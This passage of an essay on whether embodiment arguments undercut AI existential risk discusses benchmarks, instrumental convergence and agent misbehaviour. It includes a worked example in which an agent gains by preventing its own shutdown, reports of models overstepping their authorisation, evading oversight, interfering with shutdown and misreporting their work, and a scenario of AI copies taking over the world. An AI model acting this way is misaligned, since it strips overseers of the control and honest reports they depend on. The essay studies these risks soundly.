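Bakshi discusses cause and effect using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing a barometer fall is a sign of a storm, so P(storm | barometer falls) is high. But pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring on bad weather, so P(storm | *do*(barometer falls)) is no higher than on any other day. Someone who had only watched barometers could not tell these apart without assuming something about what causes what. Imagining goes further, to what would have happened if something had been different, as courts do when they ask whether a victim would have been hurt but for the defendant's action.

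Bakshi reports that language models score close to the maximum on questions about seeing and well short of it on the other two kinds. Models that reason in writing before they answer have partly closed the gap on questions about doing. According to Bakshi, most researchers think these models have become better at completing text that sounds causal, because their scores fall sharply when somebody renames the variables or makes the causal structure unfamiliar.

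That was the situation in early 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, reports that it did much better than earlier models on causal reasoning and the Sally-Anne test, even without writing out any reasoning first. So the model doesn't need to write causal-sounding explanations to solve these problems, though it might still be relying on patterns it learned in training. A harder test would require the system to discover the causes for itself.

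### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of small computer games that do this. François Chollet, who objected to the idea of a "brain in jar", designed the benchmark and co-founded the foundation.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The player has to try things, notice what changes, work out the aim and plan how to reach it. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go", so general knowledge helps little. The games do require a basic understanding of objects, geometry and physics, such as gravity and bouncing,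 and of the fact that some things on the screen pursue goals.

These games involve a perception-action loop without a robot body. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter and a player who only watches learns nothing. The games are therefore close to a direct test of Ma and Narayanan's claim that an agent can learn about causes in a digital environment with consistent rules.

The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If a good human player finishes a level in *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the AI's score for the level is

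min(1.15, *h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>.

An AI that takes 20 actions to finish a level that took the person 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores nothing. A very low score can therefore mean that the AI finished levels slowly or that it didn't finish them.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

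When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best AI score, 0.50%, according to the revised paper. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra. Both scores come from games that ARC Prize keeps off the public site, so the developers could not simply train their models on them.

Many people quoted a higher score, 99.9%, which Astra achieved with a different *harness*, the software that shows the game to the model, passes back its moves and controls what it can remember between them. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and the software condenses a long game into a summary instead of cutting off the beginning.

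Memory makes a large difference to scores. When OpenAI tested an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games in July, it scored 13.3% without these two features and 38.3% with them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had printed itself, because only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Comparing 99.9% with the 0.50% from March would be the same mistake, since the memory settings would account for part of the difference. The like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%.

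The higher figure still matters for the question of bodies, because people playing the games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, while a model on the Standard harness keeps none of its earlier reasoning except its notes. The Provider Adapter also contains no hints about how to play. ARC Prize rightly distrusts harnesses that do, since one built by researchers at Duke raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0.0% on another.

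With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems learned to finish the games. Its replays show that Astra wrote itself notes in a compact code of its own, listing where things were, which control moved which part, and its next steps in order. In one game it kept track of its position, the direction it faced and whether it was carrying anything.

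A system without a body can therefore learn by acting in an environment that is new to it. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and points out that the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals. In a real workshop or negotiation, things change while one is still thinking, and there may be no clear sign that one has succeeded.

### Long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an AI agent can manage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experts to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, the agent's chance of success is roughly

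P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>).

Here *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, which METR calls the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

METR first estimated a time horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 12 hours after correcting an error in March 2026. In May it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. The figure of about 12 hours is therefore safer to use, though it is still rough. The estimates also depend heavily on which tasks METR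 uses. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. On the new set, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 109 days on the old one.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive than it looks on METR's graph, but it doesn't affect the growth beyond 30 minutes, and recent models have horizons longer than that.

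A system that succeeds half the time is still unreliable. On METR's curve, an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length *h* × 4<sup>−1/β</sup>, where *h* is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time and β is the steepness of the curve. If β is 1, this 80% horizon is a quarter of *h*. METR (2026) cautions that the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement, because *h* and β determine the whole curve. An agent that gets better at the hardest tasks can end up with a lower estimated 80% horizon.

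Retrying tasks helps AI systems less than one might expect. METR looked at GPT-5's performance on tasks near its horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even with unlimited attempts and a way to recognise success, it would probably complete only about two-thirds. This unreliability is a greater obstacle to an existentially dangerous plan that has to work the first time than to one that can fail unnoticed and be tried again.

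METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when somebody judges the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic test. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, which he says show AI handling far shorter tasks in real work. By his account, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability in OpenAI's research grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's graph predicted.

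In November METR published results on longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

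Designing a test or scoring an argument doesn't require hands, so a body may not help. A simpler explanation for failures at these tasks is how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many solutions, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but badly where success is vaguely defined or takes years to show. The ARC-AGI-3 paper likewise says that current models can automate work where they have enough background knowledge and exact feedback.

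An embodiment theorist could reply that good judgment itself depends on the body. Antonio Damasio studied patients who could still reason logically but made bad decisions, which he attributed to their loss of the bodily signals that normally accompany a choice. If he is right, a system without such signals might reason well and still choose badly what to work on. But if developers find a way to give models good feedback on open-ended work and the weakness disappears, then it was not due to the lack of a body. Nobody has shown this yet. Still, AI systems went from almost nothing to above the average human score on ARC-AGI-3 in six months without acquiring bodies, so an embodiment theorist should be cautious about treating a current weakness as permanent.

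### Bodily concepts and bodily skills

The embodiment thesis also makes a narrower prediction, that a model trained on text should learn least about what people learn through their senses and muscles. Xu and colleagues tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025). They took about 4,400 words that people had rated on many scales, including how pleasant a thing is, how strongly people experience it through smell or touch, and how much they use their hands or feet with it. They then asked several language models, including GPT-4, for the same ratings.

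The models agreed with people best on the scales unrelated to the body, less well on the senses, and worst on movement. An embodiment theorist would expect this order, but the models are now several generations old and newer ones may do better. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on visual features, which suggests that other kinds of data can fill some of the gap without a robot. The study also measured how closely models resemble people rather than how well they perform, so a model could misjudge how much people use their feet when dancing and still be able to organise a dance festival.

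Moving is harder for machines than knowing about movement. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is known as Moravec's paradox. Like Rodney Brooks, Moravec pointed out that seeing and moving had been evolving for far longer than abstract thought. People don't notice how difficult it is to walk across a room because they do it without conscious thought.

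In New Atlas, the roboticist Cecilia Laschi gives an example of how much the body itself contributes. When a person walks on uneven ground, the knee yields slightly, which corrects the step mechanically, so the brain doesn't have to calculate the correction. A rigid robot has to control every such adjustment.

Brooks seems to have been right that perception and movement are the hard part. But engineers have built systems that write software and learn unfamiliar games before building a robot that can tidy any kitchen, so they did not have to solve movement first.

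Some robots now run on models trained with camera images, language and records of robot movements, so they learn partly from physical action. Bakshi restates the requirement for a body to address these robots, arguing that they learn in the wrong order. A child handles cups before learning the word "cup", while these models get most of their understanding of "cup" and "gently" from text and pictures on the internet, and learn to move afterwards. In Bakshi's view, this doesn't reproduce the way a person's concepts develop from bodily experience.

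That is true, but it shows only that the robots learn differently from children. Bakshi accepts that the strong claim, that a system without a body cannot achieve general intelligence, "goes beyond the available evidence", and defends the weaker claim that bodily experience provides mental structures that text alone cannot. Xu and colleagues' results fit the weaker claim. Even if the strong claim were true, it would apply only to *general* intelligence, which Bakshi defines as the ability to become competent in any domain. A system that could never become a competent plumber would lack general intelligence by this definition, but it could still be very good at planning and persuasion.

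### Learning from people who have bodies

An embodiment theorist's best reply to these successes is that language models learn from text written by people with bodies. A model can learn that hot stoves burn, for example, from the warnings of people who have touched one. On this view, the successes show only that an intelligence can use other people's bodily experience in place of its own.

Bakshi says something similar about culture. Models have the products of centuries of human learning but took no part in that learning. A model trained on court judgments has never decided a dispute, or seen a later judge follow its ruling or find a reason not to.

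It is hard to deny that the models' abilities came from embodied creatures, since without them there would have been no internet to learn from. But people also borrow knowledge. Pothos and Widdows use the term "community of knowledge" for the way that even simple parts of life depend on what countless others have found out. Hardly anyone who knows that arsenic is poisonous learned it by experience. The theorist can answer that a person at least has some experience of being ill, which gives the word "poisonous" its meaning. This difference may be important for understanding, but a poisoner who had never been ill would be no less dangerous.

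Borrowing therefore matters to existential risk only if it limits what the system can do, and there are two places where it might.

One thing an AI system cannot learn from human writing is anything too new for people to have written about. The ARC-AGI-3 games are a fairly good test of how systems handle such things. Astra may have learned its ideas of objects and gravity from people, but it could not have read how to win games that ARC Prize had kept private. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. If so, the model went beyond what it had learned from people, though in a subject that even Chalmers's imaginary thinker without senses could work in.

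The other is anything that people know how to do but have never managed to put into words, such as how hard to press when sanding a table. The theorist is probably right that an AI system can't learn this from text. This limits what the system can do with robotic hands much more than what it can do through software or by instructing people who already have the skill.

Current systems' poor judgment in long, open-ended work is therefore the weakness that should reassure people most. Defeating people who are trying to stop you is that kind of work, with no instructions and no automatic check on whether the plan is going well. But nobody has shown that lacking a body causes this weakness.

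## Whether something that is not alive can pursue goals against people

In the strongest version of the argument from mind, a sceptic accepts that a program may become extremely skilled but denies that it could ever have a reason to use its skill against people. Living things must keep themselves alive, so some events are good for them and others are bad. Nothing is good or bad for a program, the sceptic might say, so it has no reason to stop anyone from switching it off, let alone to try to run the world.

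### Why things matter to a living creature

Enactivists trace this difference back to single cells. *Enaction for QBists* (Gefter, 2024) explains their account to a group of quantum physicists. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called living things *autopoietic*, or self-creating. A cell's chemistry produces the parts that carry it out, including the membrane that separates the cell from its surroundings. Ezequiel Di Paolo, another enactivist, points out that a cell has to let in matter and energy to keep building itself, but would dissolve if it let everything through. It therefore has to open and close depending on what it needs and what is outside, and Di Paolo thinks agency begins here. A hungry bacterium swims towards sugar, and the sugar is good for it only because it has a body to maintain. Evan Thompson and Mog Stapleton write that the world becomes "a place of salience, meaning,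 and value" for such a creature.

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that no machine was in this position. Fuel flows through an engine without changing its parts, and the engine is still the same engine when the fuel runs out. An organism builds its parts from the matter and energy it takes in. The human body replaces about 330 billion cells every day, and it would die if it stopped taking in matter and energy. A robot with a flat battery is still the same machine, which is why a robot body doesn't satisfy enactivists.

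Beaulieu and Kriegman, who said much the same about phones, imagine giving a computer electricity only when it does something useful. A hungry animal would soon learn if fed this way, but the computer would learn nothing, because nothing in its organisation is directed at getting electricity. They also note that fragility isn't enough to make something alive, because whirlpools and soufflés fall apart but do nothing to prevent it.

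The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio connects this to feelings. Heffernan, in *Our Consciousness Is Linked to Our Humanity, and AI Should Extend It*, quotes a 2013 article by Damasio and Gil Carvalho that defines feelings as "mental experiences of body states". Hunger signals a need, pain an injury, and fear a threat. On this account, feelings let a creature sense how well it is staying alive, which a program isn't trying to do. The biologist Johannes Jaeger argues in *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* that organisms can set their own goals because they make themselves, whereas somebody outside an algorithm has to supply its target.

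Put together, the argument from life runs as follows.

1. Only a being to which things matter has purposes of its own.
2. Things matter only to beings that must keep themselves alive.
3. AI programs do not have to keep themselves alive.
4. Therefore AI programs have no purposes of their own, and no reason to resist or dominate anyone.

Premise 3 is true of current systems. Premise 2 is more controversial. Even Gefter thinks enactivism leaves the door to AI "open just a crack", because enactivists also describe sensorimotor and linguistic bodies, each of which maintains itself through its own processes.

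If the premises are true, they are somewhat reassuring. Evolution gave animals a fear of death and many of them a drive for rank, but a program doesn't get these automatically by becoming more intelligent. That is a good reason not to expect a machine to suddenly start resenting its makers, as machines do in films.

But the conclusion's second claim doesn't follow from its first. A system with no purposes of its own can still work towards a goal that somebody gave it, and this might be enough to bring it into conflict with people.

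### How a harmless task can lead to conflict

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends two ideas that explain how a machine could pursue goals against people. The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that a system with any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. His best-known example is a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which uses up all the Earth's resources to make them. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that strange goals are likely or that developers choose goals at random. Bostrom uses it to answer the common assumption that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would also be wise enough not to want to.

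The other idea, *instrumental convergence*, is that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to stay switched on and gather resources, as described in step 2 of the risk argument. They would also have a reason to keep their goals unchanged.

Suppose a museum has an AI agent that transcribes old letters. It can do 1,000 a week for 50 weeks, and it always chooses whatever it expects to produce the most transcribed letters. There is a 20% chance that the museum will switch it off halfway through to save money. If the agent does nothing about this, the number of letters it can expect to transcribe is

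0.8 × 50,000 + 0.2 × 25,000 = 45,000.

If the agent could make sure that nobody switched it off, the number would be 50,000. More generally, it does better by preventing a shutdown whenever

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of a shutdown, *L* is the number of letters that a shutdown would cost, and *c* is the number that the agent gives up by spending time on prevention. Here *p* × *L* is 5,000. A second computer would be worth even more, because it could double the agent's output. And if the staff wanted the agent to catalogue coins instead, it would transcribe more letters by not letting them change its task.

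The agent in this example isn't afraid of anything. An organism acts to keep itself alive, whereas the agent would stay switched on for the sake of the letters. So premises 1 to 3 of the argument from life could all be true of the agent, and it would still have a reason to resist, or at least something that affects its behaviour in the same way.

The result depends heavily on the details, though. The agent looks a year ahead, can do something about the shutdown, and counts nothing except letters. If its designers subtracted 10,000 letters for any interference with the staff, it would do better to leave them alone. If it had only one letter to transcribe, it would finish in seconds and gain almost nothing by running for longer. Instrumental convergence gives the system a reason to seek power, but other parts of its goals may outweigh that reason, as Thorstad's remark about robbing a bank suggests.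 The designers would have to think of what else to include, however, because an agent that loses points for interfering with the museum's staff might still interfere with the electricity company.

### Whether a superintelligence could be so foolish

Mitchell doubts that such a system is possible. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* she discusses AI researcher Stuart Russell's example, in which people tell a superintelligent climate control system to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, and it decides to reduce the human population to zero. She objects that Russell and Bostrom imagine a machine that is superintelligent but lacks basic common sense. In people, she says, intelligence is closely connected with emotions, desires, common sense, and a strong sense of selfhood and autonomy. She writes, "It's not at all clear that these attributes can be separated." If they can't be, the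 orthogonality thesis is false, because a machine could not become superintelligent without acquiring something like human motives.

Mitchell is probably right about common sense, if it means knowing what people want. Today's language models can usually tell what somebody means by a request, and a far more intelligent climate system would surely know that its makers wanted to survive. But a system can know what people want without acting on it. A tax lawyer who finds a loophole usually understands what the legislators intended. Russell's system could likewise understand its makers and still reduce the population to zero if its training had made it pursue only low carbon dioxide.

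The other attributes are not very reassuring. Ruthless people have emotions, desires and common sense, and nobody would want them to have superhuman intelligence. A machine with a strong sense of selfhood and autonomy might well object to people switching it off. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply similarly to the view that human intelligence is only a messy collection of rules of thumb, each good for one kind of task. They think a machine that had mastered all of them would still be dangerous.

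Mitchell could answer that most people aren't ruthless, and that a machine with human emotions would probably have compassion too. This is possible, and it would be good news. But the machine's compassion would depend on which emotions it happened to get. Intelligence alone wouldn't guarantee it, since some intelligent people have little compassion.

Mitchell's objection is also hard to combine with the argument from life. According to that argument, a machine can be brilliant and still want nothing, but according to Mitchell, brilliance may not be possible without wants. A sceptic who accepts both has to conclude that machines will never be brilliant, which is again a claim about what AI can do. The 2026 results in mathematics and unfamiliar games make that claim harder to defend than it was when she wrote in 2021.

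### Consciousness, caring and behaviour

People who argue about the motives of AI often run three questions together.

- Is the system conscious? In other words, is there something it is like to be it?
- Does it care? In other words, does anything matter to it?
- Does it behave as if it pursued a goal? In other words, does it choose actions that lead to a certain outcome in many different circumstances, and try another way when something blocks it?

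Being conscious, caring about things and pursuing goals can occur separately. On the enactivist account, things matter to a bacterium swimming towards sugar, although many people would hesitate to call it conscious. Someone daydreaming is conscious and cares about many things without pursuing any of them at that moment. A guided missile presumably isn't conscious and cares about nothing, but it pursues its target and changes course when the target turns.

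New Books Network's summary of Kathryn Nave's 2025 book *A Drive to Survive* describes a tradition in cognitive science that explains missiles and animals in the same way, as systems that use feedback to correct for disturbances. Nave, a philosopher, objects that this leaves out what is special about organisms, which are inherently unstable and continually produce themselves. She may well be right about organisms, but a missile can still hit people without being alive.

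Much of the recent debate has been about consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and that computation may not be enough for it. He concludes that conscious AI is unlikely on the present course but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026), in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, hold that intelligence alone does not produce subjective experience. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, doubts both the sweeping claim that AI is obviously not conscious and the sweeping claim that it probably already is.

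Seth's view doesn't support scepticism about existential risk. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) says that current systems are arguably already intelligent in some ways and will surely get smarter. If intelligence and consciousness are separate, a system could become much more capable without becoming conscious. He also describes how believing that AI is conscious could add to the danger. If that belief leads people to give AI systems rights, they may be unable to turn the systems off, even when the systems act against human interests.

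The risk argument requires a yes only to the third question. A system that reliably acts as if it had a goal that conflicts with human interests does the same damage whether or not anything matters to it. The philosopher John Searle, whom Heffernan quotes, pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to "leave us all drenched". If caring is like rain, a program that simulates caring doesn't really care. But an agent that only simulates wanting money can still send real invoices, and customers may pay them.

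Mitchell warns against reading too much into psychological words, reviving a complaint that the computer scientist Drew McDermott made in 1976. McDermott said that programmers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL" and were then misled by the names. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether it still seemed to understand anything. Mitchell has the same worry about Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, who said that the goal of the Go program AlphaGo was to beat the best human players. The warning is a good one, and anybody who says that an AI system "wants" power ought to be able to describe the behaviour they mean. But AlphaGo did beat the best players, and it would have done so however people described it. Fleming also defends using psychological terms for AI models, which he doesn't regard as "wild anthropomorphism" because the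 models now have capacities that scientists until recently associated firmly with human minds.

An enactivist can still reasonably reply that animals keep trying because they have to, even in situations that nothing has prepared them for. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but it doesn't resist when someone takes it off the wall. Perhaps any system without needs also stops at the first obstacle its designers didn't foresee. If so, AI would be much safer. This claim is about behaviour, so people can check it by observing what AI agents do when something gets in their way.

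### Agents that go beyond their instructions

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October for complex tasks with less human help. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* attributes the decision to the model's behavior in OpenAI's internal tests. The model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes tried to use external tools or services when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and at times failed to report accurately what it had or had not done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*.

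The same model was less prone than earlier ones to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Customers have little use for an agent that gives up easily, so developers have a commercial reason to train agents to persist. At least some of this persistence seems to come from training, whereas the enactivist expected it to come from need.

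After some of its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own figures from one test, and the Otago Daily Times notes that OpenAI has also warned that Astra can at times evade human oversight. Still, Astra is the more capable model, so the difference is evidence against the idea that overstepping comes automatically with intelligence. In the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, overstepping became bad enough that OpenAI cancelled the release.

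OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it follows human intent, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

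In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research also reported experiments in which some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down.

### Imitation, training and contrived tests

None of these findings shows that a model wants to go on existing, and there are at least three simpler explanations. The first is imitation. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to be turned off, so a model in a similar situation may act as a character in such a story would. The second is that the behaviour is a by-product of training. If developers reward a model for finishing tasks, it may treat limits on its actions as obstacles. The third is that the tests may be contrived. Researchers often set up situations where the model can't both finish its task and do as it is told, and these may be rare in ordinary use.

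The last explanation is a good reason not to treat the results as estimates of how often agents will misbehave in an office, but a less convincing reason to ignore them. OpenAI also found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra in tests, and it took them seriously enough to give up a product it had planned to sell.

People should worry somewhat less about a model that is only imitating hostility, because it may drop the part when the wording of the task changes and so may be less likely to keep up a hostile plan for months. But the imitation can still have real effects. An actor playing a poisoner harms nobody because the poison is a prop, but an AI agent with access to a company's accounts can move the company's money.

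The training explanation fits the Astra models best. It accounts for the large differences between models that the same company built, and for the combination of less laziness and more overstepping in GPT-6.1. It is also consistent with the argument for existential risk, which requires only that training leave a system with misaligned goals, like those of the museum's agent, not that machines develop a will to live. Developers can sometimes train such behaviour away, as the fall from 48% to none suggests, although GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a later version can still have the problem.

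This behaviour falls well short of a bid for power. GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its limits while doing jobs people had given it, and the reports don't describe any attempt to gain control over anyone. But most of these jobs were probably short. In the museum example, the agent had more to gain from preventing a shutdown the longer its task went on, so tests on short jobs may reveal little about how an agent would behave on a year-long task. Developers are trying to build agents that can do longer tasks.

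## How a system without a body can affect the physical world

Cegłowski pointed out that Stephen Hawking could not force his cat into a carrier. Hawking could, however, have asked somebody else to do it. An AI system without a body can likewise act through people, and also through any machine that takes instructions from a computer. The argument from dependence is compatible with this, so the disagreement is about how much a program can get done this way when people are free to refuse.

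### Skilled people on another planet

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky asks the reader to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and so should also worry about a large population of AI systems without bodies.

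Karnofsky supposes that the AI systems work together against humanity, whatever their motives, and asks whether they could win. He assumes that each can do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer, but not that they are superintelligent. The danger in his scenario comes from how many there are.

He estimates their number from the fact that developing an AI system takes far more computing than running it. If developing the system takes *C* units of computing and running one copy for a year takes *c*, the developer could use that much computing again to run *C*/*c* copies for a year. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra and assumes that the first such system arrives around 2036. He gets several hundred million copies, which is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn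 money, rent more computers, and look for ways to run more copies on the same machines.

AI systems would also need somewhere safe from people who wanted to switch them off. Karnofsky calls this an "AI headquarters" and suggests that human allies could own it on the systems' behalf, which would make it hard for the authorities to spot. He concedes that people's ability to unplug servers would hinder the systems, but expects a large population of them to find some way around it. He calls his account of how they might do this speculative.

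People can do a lot from a distance. Executives run factories they have never visited, and fraudsters empty bank accounts in countries they have never been to. If a person can do these things with a keyboard, lacking a body is not much of an obstacle to a program that is equally good at them.

In other ways the analogy makes the AI systems look stronger than they are. People on another planet would have their own food and power, which nobody on Earth could cut off, whereas AI systems run on hardware that people own. The imagined people also have bodies, so a surgeon among them could talk a student through an operation she had performed herself. Large numbers are also less useful when only a few people can do the physical work. If a plan needs 1,000 hours of skilled laboratory work, a hundred million planners can't make the person at the bench work much faster. Copies of one model may also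 make the same mistakes, whereas a hundred million people would make different ones.

But the analogy also leaves out an advantage AI systems have, which is that companies give them access to accounts, code and customer records, while people on another planet would have to get into our institutions from outside. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same model can carry very different risks depending on whether it answers single questions or works inside software that gives it tools, memory and time. So how much a skilled AI system can do depends on which people and machines it can reach.

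### Paying people

The simplest way for a program to get physical work done is to pay someone to do it. The program supplies the money and a description of the job.

In February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* lists deliveries, taking photos and attending events as examples of the work, and says that workers receive cryptocurrency when they finish. According to Semafor, an agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. Other advertisements on the site offered $30 an hour for counting pigeons in Washington and $100 an hour for playing exhibition badminton.

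So far RentAHuman seems to work badly. Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*, citing WIRED, reports that more than 518,000 people had signed up by mid-February. Semafor reports just over 11,000 job advertisements, or about one for every 47 people. Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, describes a $40 parcel pickup that attracted 30 applicants and still didn't get done. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter tried to earn money through the site and made nothing.

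Many of these problems are normal for a new marketplace, and better websites could fix them, but others are harder to fix. An agent can't tell whether a worker has done the job unless somebody sends it evidence, and the evidence may be false. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, and that nobody wrote contract or labour law for AI employers. A person or company therefore usually has to stand behind the agent when a bank or landlord wants to know who is paying. Ma and Narayanan's imaginary money-making agent needed its human partner at these same points.

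Another limit is that a program can buy only what people are willing to sell. Many people will deliver beer to a stranger, but far fewer would knowingly help attack a city. To get that kind of help, a program would have to hide the job's purpose or change somebody's mind.

### Persuading people

In at least one setting, AI systems are already better than expert humans at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a partner who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers assigned partners at random and didn't tell participants whether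 they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI systems also outperformed professional canvassers by 5.9 points and members of the public by 8.2. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

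In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems won mainly by writing more. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human speed and length, the systems lost their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. An AI system therefore doesn't need uncanny insight into human psychology to get these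 results, but that isn't very reassuring, because nobody has to make it write slowly outside an experiment.

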